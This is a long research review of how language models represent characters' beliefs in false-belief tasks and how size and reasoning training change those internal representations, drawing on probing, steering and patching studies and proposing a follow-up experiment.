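The standard test is the *false-belief task*, which the psychologists Wimmer and Perner gave to children in the early 1980s. In the story, Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. The children are asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate, and the right answer is the blue cupboard. None of the children aged 3 to 4 gave that answer, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9, according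 to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026).

A model can get this right by distinguishing where the chocolate is (the green cupboard) from where Maxi thinks it is (the blue one). But a model that always named the first location would also pass, so careful studies add a *true-belief* version, in which Maxi sees the move and should look in the green cupboard.

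### Where things are

Pretrained models keep track of objects in a text. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier evidence. Linear probes can read an object's current state from the activations, and researchers can change that state by editing the activations. Models seem to label each object by its order of mention, such as "first" or "second", and a small set of attention heads uses these labels to find what belongs to the object.

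In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested when this ability appears. They took OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at many points during training and gave them stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". The model passed if it gave the right place a higher probability than the wrong one.

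Accuracy on such factual questions generally rose earlier than accuracy on false beliefs, and ended higher. This order fits the idea that tracking beliefs builds on tracking facts, though the factual questions may just be easier. The Pythia models stayed at chance on the belief questions at every size. The OLMo 2 models had seen about ten times as much text, and their 7B and 13B versions improved on the belief questions late in training, but the 1B version did not.

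### Reading a character's belief from the activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of characters' beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct, using BigToM, a set of short stories built from templates. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The researchers added a statement about the milk and trained a probe on each attention head's output at the last token. They trained it to predict whether Noor would believe the statement or, separately, whether a reader who knows everything would.

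| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | True for both | False for Noor, true for the reader |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | False for both | True for Noor, false for the reader |

The reader's view could be predicted from many attention heads. Predictions of Noor's view were no better than guessing for most heads, but they were over 80% accurate for a group in the middle layers.

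The result for Noor is more impressive than the one for the reader. The reader's view depends only on whether the statement describes the new milk or the old, while Noor's also depends on whether she saw the swap. A linear probe can't combine these two facts itself, so the model must already have combined them.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads in the direction that their probes associated with a statement being true for the character but false for the reader. The table shows how often the models correctly answered questions about the character's belief, and how often they did so in both versions of the same story.

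| Model | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random directions changed little, but the steering made Mistral much better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek improved on one version and got worse on the other, so the steering seems mainly to have made it favour the outdated answer.

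*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* extended the probing to Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Probes decoded the reader's view with 95% accuracy even in the smallest model, which suggests that decoding it requires very little understanding of the story. The probe may only detect that the statement matches the latest event. Probes for the character's view reached about 60% in Pythia-12B and 80% in Llama-2-13B. Accuracy increased with model size, and fine-tuning the models into assistants added up to 29 points for the 7B Llama model but hardly anything for the 70B one.

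The probes' accuracy on the character's view also depended on wording. Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered it, as did adding an unrelated second statement. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story generally lowered accuracy too, though it should have helped. Telling the model what the character had believed at the start raised accuracy. Accuracy on the reader's view stayed at about 95% or higher throughout.

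Steering worked better here than in Zhu and colleagues' study. The share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91% in Llama-2-13B-chat and from 78% to 95% in Llama-2-70B. The separate scores for the two versions are less reliable. For the base Llama-2-13B they are 85% and 88%, which would mean it answered both versions correctly for at least 73% of stories, but the reported figure is 66%. The scores probably come from different steering settings.

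### How a model looks a belief up

Prakash and colleagues worked out how a model gets from the story to the answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. What does Carla believe the cup contains? The model reaches "coffee" in four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee the second.
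2. It copies the labels of the character and the container to the drink they belong with. The activation at "coffee" now also carries "second character" and "second container".
3. When the question arrives, the labels for Carla and the cup move to the last token. Attention searches the story for a drink with matching labels and brings back that drink's own label, "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
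4. Attention then uses "second drink" to find the word itself, "coffee". This is the *answer lookback*.

The researchers tested each step by patching. Suppose that in another story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The answer to the same question is now "tea", the first drink. The researchers copy the activation at the last token from this story into the original one. If the activation already contains the word, the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the label "first drink", the model should fetch the first drink of the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories.

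In all 80 stories tested, patching between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea". The answer "beer" is strong evidence for the labels, because we wouldn't expect it from a model that simply carried the answer forward.

The model uses a *visibility lookback* to process sentences such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions". It attaches a label to the sentence, and later tokens use a copy of that label to retrieve information about Bob, so the model treats Carla as knowing about the beer. To test this, the researchers patched activations from a story in which Carla could see Bob into one in which she could not, to see whether the answer about the bottle would change from "unknown" to "beer".

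Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In the layers between, patching worked only when done in both places together, as one would expect if the two copies of the label have to match. Stories with only two characters could not show exactly what the model retrieves.

No one in these stories has a false belief. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. The experiments therefore show how a model distinguishes knowledge from ignorance. To track a false belief, the model would also have to recover a fact that is no longer true. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism carries over to BigToM, where characters do have false beliefs.

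As the model reads the story, it stores labelled facts at the story's tokens. It combines them into a representation of Carla's belief about the cup only when a question requires it, so a probe applied before the question may have no such representation to find.

### False beliefs, false photographs and copied lists

The same mechanisms might also be used for things other than beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared three situations with the same structure.

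In the belief version, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows it. In the third version, a line of Python makes `b` a copy of the list `a`, and `a` then changes. The copy keeps the old value. If `b` were only another name for `a`, it would have changed too.

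The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with that head's output on a partner prompt, and measured how far the answer shifted. The heads with the largest effects were in layers 29 to 35 when the two prompts differed only in whether the belief was out of date, and in layers 36 to 46 when they differed only in the answer. When the prompts differed in both ways, the sum of the two sets of effects predicted the result with a correlation of 0.98. Gemma-2-27B showed the same division, with a correlation of 0.99.

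So the model seems to detect a mismatch between a representation and the world, then retrieve the old or new value accordingly. The heads that detected an outdated belief also detected outdated photographs and copied lists. The effect profiles for the three tasks had correlations between 0.76 and 0.90.

Sahin and colleagues also steered 22 of these heads in Qwen towards "out of date", using directions taken from each task. The table shows each direction's effect on a task as a share of the effect of that task's own direction.

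| Direction taken from | Belief questions | Photograph questions | Code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A direction learned from photographs changed answers about Alice's belief slightly more than one learned from beliefs did. But in people, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which psychologists take as evidence of machinery specialised for thinking about other minds. Transfer to photographs and code was much weaker, so the three tasks share only part of the signal. The stories also came from only three templates, and Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the models also have belief-specific circuits.

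### Whose belief?

If a model records that Alice's information is out of date, retrieves the location she last saw and uses it to answer, it has done what the task requires. Its use of general abilities such as memory doesn't show that it fails to track beliefs, because people also use them when they reason about each other. A stronger objection is that a mismatch signal alone doesn't contain enough information.

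Suppose the truck moves twice, from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and then to Oak Street. Alice left before the first move, and Carol left between the two. Both have false beliefs, but Alice would look on Elm Avenue and Carol on Juniper Lane. A signal that only marks a belief as out of date can't distinguish Alice's belief from Carol's. The character labels that Prakash and colleagues found could distinguish them. Sahin and colleagues used only two locations and one update, so they couldn't test how the two mechanisms work together.

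Some behavioural evidence suggests that models confuse whose belief is out of date. In Rivière and colleagues' stories, the character who moves the object always knows where it is. But when asked about this character's belief, OLMo 2 13B leaned towards the old location if the *other* character had missed the move. A mismatch signal not tied to a particular character could produce this error, although nobody examined the model's activations.

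Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a result more specific to belief. They gave models such as Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B contexts like "Anna believes the cup is blue, but in reality it is red." They then searched the activations for small groups of directions that controlled the answer.

At the colour word, the directions that changed the model's answer about Anna's belief changed its answer about reality almost as much, so the model apparently stores both colours in the same form. The difference between belief and reality appeared at the end of the question, where another set of directions determined which colour the model reported. When the researchers patched in these directions from a story with a different colour, the answer switched from the real colour to the one Anna believed, never to the colour in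 the other story.

Removing this selector from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The selector for reality was largely separate from the one for belief, which is hard to reconcile with a single signal that is on for outdated information and off otherwise. But Steele and colleagues' stories state the belief outright, whereas Sahin and colleagues' models had to infer it, so the two studies may have found different stages of the process.

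In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word also distinguished believed colours from real ones with perfect accuracy. But the directions that controlled the answer at that word did not distinguish between them. Someone who used only probes could easily have misidentified where the model separates belief from reality.

Steele and colleagues also tested whether the closed model gpt-4o-mini revises a character's belief. The text said what colour Anna believed a cup to be, and someone then painted it another colour. The model gave the new colour as her belief 91% of the time when she saw this happen, and the old colour 84% of the time when she didn't. Its answers mostly depended on what Anna had seen, as tracking her belief requires.

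### Larger models and the word "thinks"

Larger models do better on only some of these tasks. On Steele and colleagues' short stories, three models of about 3 billion parameters were unreliable or swayed by which colour came last, while three 7B models succeeded. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 models a harder set of 192 stories and found that larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones.

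The wording of the question explains much of this. Some questions ended with a belief, like "John thinks the book is in the", and others with an action, like "John goes to get the book from the". The table shows how often each model chose the *old* location, calculated from their accuracy figures for OLMo 2 after pretraining. An ideal model would choose it 100% of the time when John missed the move and 0% of the time when he saw it.

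| Question and story | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goes to get", missed the move | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| "goes to get", saw the move | 23% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| "thinks", missed the move | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| "thinks", saw the move | 25% | 31% | 81% | 65% |

With "thinks" in the prompt, the 13B model chose the old location in most stories, even when John had watched the object move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that writers tend to use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong, and "knows" when it is right. A model that has learned this pattern from text will treat "thinks" as a sign of a false belief. People show a similar but weaker effect on the same stories.

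The researchers also steered OLMo 2 7B Instruct using the average difference between activations for the two wordings. Adding this "think vector" to the action questions improved the model's answers about false beliefs but worsened those about true beliefs.

Larger models are more inclined to name the old location, but they also distinguish better between stories in which John sees everything that happens and stories in which he doesn't. The difference between the two kinds of story grows from 2 points in the 1B model to 58 in the 32B model for the action questions, and from 4 to 33 for "thinks". The bias toward the old location hides some of this improvement because it also grows with size. On a benchmark containing only false beliefs, both the bias and the ability would raise a model's score.

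The effect of "thinks" was even stronger in models with reasoning training. But the study measured only the probability of the next word, so these models could not write out their reasoning before they answered.

Phrasing also affects whether models acknowledge a user's false beliefs. Earlier work had found that even capable models were bad at this. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* (2026) tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief and found that the weakness was slight or absent for some phrasings. Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%, so many of the failures came from judging whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it.

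### Beliefs in a chain of thought

Nearly all these experiments test a model that reads a short story and answers in a word or two, but *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* also examined chains of thought. In 38.5% of the chains, the models checked the facts when they should only have confirmed what the user believed, and accuracy on false claims fell by 49.8% in those chains. This evidence comes from the text of the chains, not from activations, so it can't show whether the models had represented the user's belief correctly before they started checking.

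Writing out a character's belief could change how a model handles it. When a story says only what a character could see, the model has to infer the belief. Steele and colleagues found that, in such stories, switching which event the character saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer 99% of the time. When the story stated the belief directly, adding a sentence about what the character saw made no difference. A model that writes "so Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard" has turned an inference into a statement it can look up. This should help if the statement is right, but if it is wrong, the model may later use it instead of the part of the story that contradicts it.

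## What changes with size and with reasoning training

Sosis found almost no sign of an early answer, while Boppana and colleagues found strong signs in DeepSeek-R1. Their experiments differed in at least five ways.

| | Sosis | Boppana and colleagues, on R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.5 to 14 billion | 671 billion |
| Reasoning training | No | Yes |
| Questions with early answers | None found | Mostly recall |
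| Chain of thought | Short | Long |
| Probe | Reads one token | Reads all tokens so far |

Sosis's main questions were elementary maths problems. Differences in size, training, task, text length or probe could each explain some of the contrast. Even two settings for each would give 32 possible experiments, and these are only two of them. The choice of probe matters a great deal, since single-token probes also failed on R1.

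Some of these factors are hard to separate. Reasoning training makes the chains longer, so a comparison of trained and untrained models usually compares long texts with short ones. The same question can also be harder for a small model, which may have to work out an answer that a large one recalls. No study has varied all five factors independently, but several hold some of them fixed.

### One family at several sizes

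Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether models retain information about which items are paired in a prompt. Each prompt contains a list of names paired with tasks, some distracting text, and a question about one name's task. A linear probe predicts that task from the activation at the end of the question. With six pairs, the probe would be right 16.7% of the time if it could detect only which tasks were listed.

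The test covered Pythia models, which share a design and training data, at many points during pretraining. At 160 and 410 million parameters, the probe's final score was near or below the 16.7% baseline. At 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion, it was between 65% and 71%. So the information became readable somewhere between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and further growth made little difference to the final score.

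A second version of the experiment used separate data to choose the layer. It reached 97% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and again showed no reliable improvement during training for the 410-million-parameter model. Above 1 billion parameters, the details of the measurement therefore mattered more than model size.

Steering also worked better later in pretraining. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia-1.4B's activations towards the right task in cases the model had got wrong. Early in training, this corrected 9 of 324 errors, compared with 5 for a random push of the same strength. At the end, it corrected 241 of 271, compared with 21 for a random push. The layer they steered differed between checkpoints, which may account for part of the increase. Still, steering that fails on a weakly trained model may work after more training.

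### One model at successive stages of training

The same study followed OLMo-2-7B from the pretrained model to the finished assistant. The first stage after pretraining, *supervised fine-tuning*, teaches the model to imitate example answers. It reduced errors from 194 to 58 in 400 trials, and probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. The next two stages, which trained the model to prefer the better of two answers and then applied reinforcement learning, left both figures almost unchanged.

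Sosis's chat models had already been through similar fine-tuning. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the largest change in what a probe can read comes when a pretrained model becomes a chat model, before any reasoning training. But the pattern was observed in only one model on one task, and the researchers note that the jump does not show when the representation formed.

To examine reinforcement learning more closely, they used a version of Olmo-3-7B trained on programming problems. Over 2,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on lists of ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the probe's score showed no trend. With 300 trials per checkpoint, that fall is barely larger than sampling error. The probe's stability is also uncertain, because in another measurement during training on code, the score of a probe refitted at every checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792, and that of a probe fitted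 only at the start fell to 0.714.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, compared how 13 checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OLMo-2-1B represent mistakes. At each checkpoint, they inserted an arithmetic error into an early step of a correct GSM8K solution and trained a probe to detect the error at a later number that depended on that step.

The model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The probe's AUC for the main type of error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 with no clear trend, and results for two other types were similar. As a control, Bangera and Gupta trained a probe to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. This probe reached 0.93 at the final answer but was near chance during the reasoning, so the training had changed the activations mainly where the model gives its answer.

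They conclude that reinforcement learning changes the model's output but not its representation of errors. Their data can't fully support this, because the probe scores had little room to rise. In a follow-up with more examples, probes at an earlier layer averaged 0.983 out of a maximum of 1. The training raised accuracy by only three points, and the chains were only about 180 tokens long. Training that teaches a model to write thousands of tokens and reconsider its answers could have a larger effect.

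### What reasoning training adds

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether reasoning training teaches new abilities or better use of old ones. They compared pretrained models with reasoning models built from them. Some of the reasoning models had learned by reinforcement learning alone, and others by *distillation*, which means imitating the chains of a stronger reasoning model. They tested the idea by building a hybrid:

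1. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or changing approach.
2. For each type, they trained a steering vector that pushes the pretrained model towards what the reasoning model would write.
3. The pretrained model then solved new problems. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations selected a type and the matching vector steered the pretrained model.

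They then measured how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid made up:

share recovered = (hybrid − pretrained) / (reasoning − pretrained)

For example, Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of GSM8K problems, its reinforcement-trained version solved 97.2%, and the hybrid solved 95.5%. The hybrid therefore recovered about 94% of the gain from reinforcement training. The table averages the results over GSM8K and two sets of harder maths problems.

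| Reasoning training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7–8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 95% | 81% | 62% | – | 68% |
| Distillation from R1 | – | −2% | −3% | 19% | 20% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (QwQ) | – | – | – | – | 20% |

The reinforcement-trained models average 76%. The paper reports an average of 11% for the distilled models, which matches the table only if it includes QwQ-32B. Without QwQ-32B, the average is about 8%. The three 32B reasoning models all start from Qwen2.5-32B, so size and pretraining can't explain the difference between them.

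Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches new steps. Their controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. For two of the reinforcement-trained models, the hybrid recovered about 77% on two benchmarks, compared with 20 to 28% when the type of step was chosen at random. Random steering vectors made the pretrained model worse.

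The second half is less certain because, as the researchers acknowledge, low recovery might only mean that they failed to find good vectors. The hybrid also needs the reasoning model at every token, so it doesn't show that the pretrained model could organise its own reasoning. On the harder problems, the hybrids for the 7B and 32B reinforcement-trained models recovered only 49 to 60%, so those models may also have gained new abilities.

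A model without reasoning training may be able to check and revise an estimate but rarely do so in its own chains of thought. If so, a belief probe applied to those chains would have few revisions to detect.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied one such behaviour, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning to try another. They gave the same reasoning chains to Llama-3.1-8B and to the reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it on R1's outputs. For each model, they computed a steering vector from activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before a change of approach. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

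Adding the pretrained model's vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither this vector nor the reasoning model's own vector had this effect on the pretrained model. So the direction existed before reasoning training, but only the reasoning model responded to it by changing course. This fits the table above, where steering the same pretrained model recovered none of the gap.

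Ward and colleagues examined only one reasoning model. The direction was also active in much of the text where no change of approach followed, so it can be at most part of the mechanism.

### Reused parts or a new organisation?

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* seems to contradict this picture. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared four pretrained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their reasoning versions, and argue that reasoning training reorganises a model's internal activity as a whole.

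They took one activation at the end of each sentence, compressed it, and fitted a model with a small number of hidden states, each with its own rule for how the activation changes by the next sentence. They then scored how far the switching between states was from uniform, where 0 means that every state is equally likely to come next. The reasoning model scored higher in all four pairs, with 0.61 against 0.39 in the smallest pair and 0.60 against 0.55 in the largest.

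The states did not consistently last longer, despite the paper's title. The chance of staying in the same state rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in the Llama pair but hardly changed in the 1.5B and 14B Qwen pairs. The increase was clearer in a more controlled test, which used GSM8K problems that both versions solved and fixed the number of states at five. The average stay in a state rose from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences in the 14B pair and from 2.2 to 4.7 in the 1.5B pair.

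Correctness therefore doesn't explain the difference. Shuffling the sentences removed the fitted model's predictive advantage, so that advantage depends on sentence order. But each model wrote its own chains. A reasoning model may spend ten sentences checking one result, and activations that follow the text would appear to stay in one state. Ward and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both models the same chains.

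The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Harrasse and colleagues tested four reasoning models, three trained by distillation and the fourth QwQ-32B. For these kinds of training, Venhoff and colleagues also found changes beyond better use of existing abilities. And a model that has learned when to check and when to move on would switch between states in a more orderly way, even if it could already do each step before training.

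The studies disagree about where the structure comes from. Harrasse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 of R1's reasoning chains, and the number of states in use on MATH-500 rose from 2 to 9 in the first quarter of training. They conclude that the structure is not inherited from pretraining. But elsewhere in the paper they suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens existing structure, though they tested no model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The evidence suggests that distillation really does reorganise the model to some extent. The best evidence so far on reinforcement learning suggests that it mainly helps models use abilities they already have, at least in mathematics.

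### Chat and distilled models at three sizes

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models of several sizes with R1-distilled models of the same sizes. They tested whether the answer appears inside the model at the same time as it appears in the text.

The researchers used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which words that activation makes most likely. They counted the model as committed when this gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. Their score is the share of reasoning steps at which this measure and the text matched on whether the model had reached the answer.

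The distilled model scored 0.005 lower than the chat model at 7B, 0.056 higher at 14B and 0.106 lower at 32B. Most of the 32B difference comes from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and it shrinks to 0.012 without that benchmark. There is no consistent effect of training or size in these results.

The mix of mismatches changed more. At 32B, the share in which the model kept writing while the measure barely moved fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, and the share in which the measure strongly contradicted the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

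None of these scores measures how much a model knows about its answer. A model that had no early answer and wrote none would score perfectly. The lens also tests for the correct answer even when the model is going to give a wrong one, and it may detect the word the model is about to write rather than a belief. In one example, the probability of the answer 16 jumped from 0 to 1 only when the model wrote "the minimum value is 16", although the model had already derived it in the previous step.

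Li and colleagues also tried to remove the answer from the activations, a method called *direction ablation*. If d is the direction that the output step uses for the answer's token, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − α (h · d) d

With α = 1, this removes the part of h that points along d. Larger values reverse that part, so with α = 10 a component of 2 becomes −18. They tried 1, 3, 5 and 10, and reported results for the value that changed the answer's probability most. The table shows how often this switched the model's answer between right and wrong at the most affected of four layers. The last column gives the average over all four. ProsQA is a logic task with made-up words.

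| Model | MATH-500 | ProsQA | GPQA-Diamond | Average, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 8% | 7% | 8.0% |
| R1-distilled, 7B | 12% | 38% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25% | 30% | 0% | 10.4% |
| R1-distilled, 32B | 40% | 55% | 10% | 19.2% |

The effects look larger in the distilled models and slightly larger at 32B. But the 32B figures come from only 20 questions per benchmark. The highest, 55%, is 11 questions, compared with 6 for the chat model, and that difference could easily be chance. The difference on ProsQA at 7B, about 23 of 60 questions compared with 5, is much less likely to be chance.

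Even that contrast may not be about beliefs. Some altered models repeated fragments of the made-up word "wumpus", such as "ump", or wrote "wumpu" instead of the whole word. Removing a word's output direction can stop a model from writing the word whether or not the model had already chosen it. Li and colleagues also don't report a control with random directions. The experiment shows that these directions matter for producing the answer at both sizes, but it can't show that either model formed its answer early.

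### When reasoning changes the answer

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) made a simpler comparison. They measured how often a chain of thought changed the answer a model would have given at once, using multiple-choice questions covering everyday knowledge, short stories, law-school puzzles and science.

Chat models changed their answer in 25% of cases, models with full reasoning training in 24%, and distilled models in 65%. When the fully trained models changed an answer, they were more likely than the chat models to correct a mistake. Distilled models usually started uncertain, and their confidence often rose sharply at the last step. The comparison includes three 32B models descended from Qwen2.5-32B, one of each kind.

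"Reasoning model" is too broad a category to predict when an answer appears. QwQ-32B and the R1-distilled 32B model have the same origin and size, and both write long chains, but they belong to groups with very different rates of change. Late answers in distilled models also fit the attention-probe results, where the smaller models distilled from R1 settled on an answer much later than R1 did.

The 65% may partly reflect poor first answers. Distilled models were trained on examples with long reasoning before the answer, so answering immediately is unfamiliar to them. A model can give a poor immediate answer and still hold useful information about the answer that a probe might find.

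A model's ability to calculate without writing out steps doesn't seem to depend on reasoning training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that meaningless filler text before the answer improved accuracy both in Kimi K2, which has no reasoning training, and in the reasoning-trained Kimi K2.5.

### From small models to large ones

A sound positive result in a small model without reasoning training shows that the effect requires neither large size nor reasoning training. Cox and colleagues' chat models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, had readable answers to simple yes-or-no questions before they began to reason. This is evidence against the claim that early answers appear only in large reasoning models.

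An effect found in a small model won't necessarily be stronger in a larger one, or work in the same way. In the belief stories, larger models were better at distinguishing what a character had seen, but also more biased towards the old location. A model can also have an ability it doesn't use, as with the direction for changing course in Llama-3.1-8B.

A null result in a small model is much weaker evidence about large ones. A researcher who tested only the 160- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models would have found no readable pairs, and might have concluded that the design or the training data could not produce them. But the next larger Pythia model, which has the same design and training data, does have readable pairs.

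Such a null is still some evidence. Suppose someone thinks a large model is equally likely to track its answer or not. Suppose also that a small model would give a null result 95% of the time if the large one doesn't track its answer, and 70% of the time if it does. After a null, the probability that the large model tracks its answer falls from 50% to

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) = 42%

If the 70% were 20%, it would fall to 17%. These percentages are invented, but they show that the inference depends on how often small models lack something that large ones have. The Pythia result suggests that this is common near the size at which an ability first appears.

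A null result is also stronger evidence if it holds across model sizes and types of training. Xu and colleagues found that the answer appeared similarly late on digit counting in a 7B chat model and in Qwen3-32B, which has reasoning training. The most likely explanation is that neither model could do the task without writing. Sosis also found a null result across a range of sizes, but used a kind of probe that can miss early answers.

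Direct-answer accuracy helps distinguish these cases. On DecisionDepth, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.8% without a chain of thought, about the same as chance (17.9%), so we would not expect a probe to find an early answer. On the logic puzzles, Han and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-4B scored 58% without a chain of thought in a pilot, against 16.7% by chance. Their probe still found nothing, which may reflect the probe's limits more than the model's.

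Results can also carry over from one stage of training to another if the representations stay similar. The case for this is strongest between a chat model and the same model after a modest amount of reinforcement learning, where the probes for pairs and for arithmetic errors changed little or moderately. Researchers should still refit the probe, because the one Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted at the start of training on code lost 15 points, about twice as much as the refitted probes lost.

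However, models with similar representations can still behave differently. Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version share a direction in their activations that makes only the distilled version backtrack. Similarly, a probe for the answer might work equally well in a chat model and a reasoning model even if only the reasoning model used the answer to decide what to check next.

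## An experiment that could decide the question

An experiment could separate the effects of size, training, task and probe by varying model size and training stage independently, matching question difficulty to each model, and taking every measurement on the same chains of thought. The researchers should publish their criteria for success and failure before collecting data.

### Which models to use

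Ideally, the experiment would use models of about 4 billion, 14 billion and at least 70 billion parameters from one open model family. Each size would have a base (pretrained) model, plus a chat model and a reasoning model trained separately from that base.

The Ministral 3 models, from the company Mistral, come close to what this experiment requires. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes all three versions at 3B, 8B and 14B, with the chat and reasoning models trained separately. However, Mistral made every size by cutting down the same 24B model and retraining the result, so the sizes may share quirks. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) has already compared these nine models, but not on how they track beliefs.

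Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has all three versions at 7B and 32B. But its chat models have had reasoning training, because they start from a model already fine-tuned on long reasoning (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). In a test at 7B, starting from that model raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. Even the base models were trained on some reasoning text late in pretraining.

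The data are public, so researchers could train the missing chat models directly from the base models. All the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the 32B reasoning model took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. At the paper's price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is at most about $440,000, and a chat model should cost less. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists base and chat models for the older Olmo 2 at four sizes from 1B to 32B, but Olmo 2 was not built for long texts.

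The choice is worse at 70B and above:

- *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) lists a 70B Llama chat model and an R1-distilled 70B Llama. DeepSeek trained the distilled model from the chat model, not from a base model.
- The 70B model in *K2-V2* (2025) is fully open, but its developers added data meant to shape its reasoning before fine-tuning.
- Nvidia has released base and finished versions of its 120B and 550B models, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), all the finished models have reasoning training. Some of their layers also pass a running summary from token to token, which could change where a belief is stored.

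The main experiment should therefore use the nine Ministral models. A follow-up can then use Olmo 3 32B (with a newly trained chat model) and the two 70B Llama models to test whether the results hold at larger sizes.

### Questions matched to each model

The experiment should set the difficulty by each model's direct-answer accuracy, measured on separate questions, and not by the name of a benchmark.

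Suppose a parcel passes between four people under written rules, and the model has to say who ends up with it. Most models can probably follow one handover at once, but not eight. For each model, the researchers would choose two levels:

- *Immediate* questions, which the model gets right at least 90% of the time without a chain of thought.
- *Worked* questions, on which it scores close to chance (25%) without a chain and about 85 to 90% with one.

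Researchers should choose a number of handovers rather than individual questions, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of the hard questions right, and sorting question by question would count those as easy.

Half the questions at each level should test knowledge instead. The immediate questions should require one fact, and the worked ones should require several linked facts. If early answers depend on direct-answer accuracy, both kinds of task should show the same pattern.

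Each question needs at least three candidates, and four is convenient. With only two, just one candidate is wrong, so when the model is about to name it, a probe that can predict the final answer can also predict the next name. The candidates should be names, not option letters. Han and colleagues had to abandon a test on Llama-3.1-8B because the model went through options A to D in order and then stated its conclusion without a letter.

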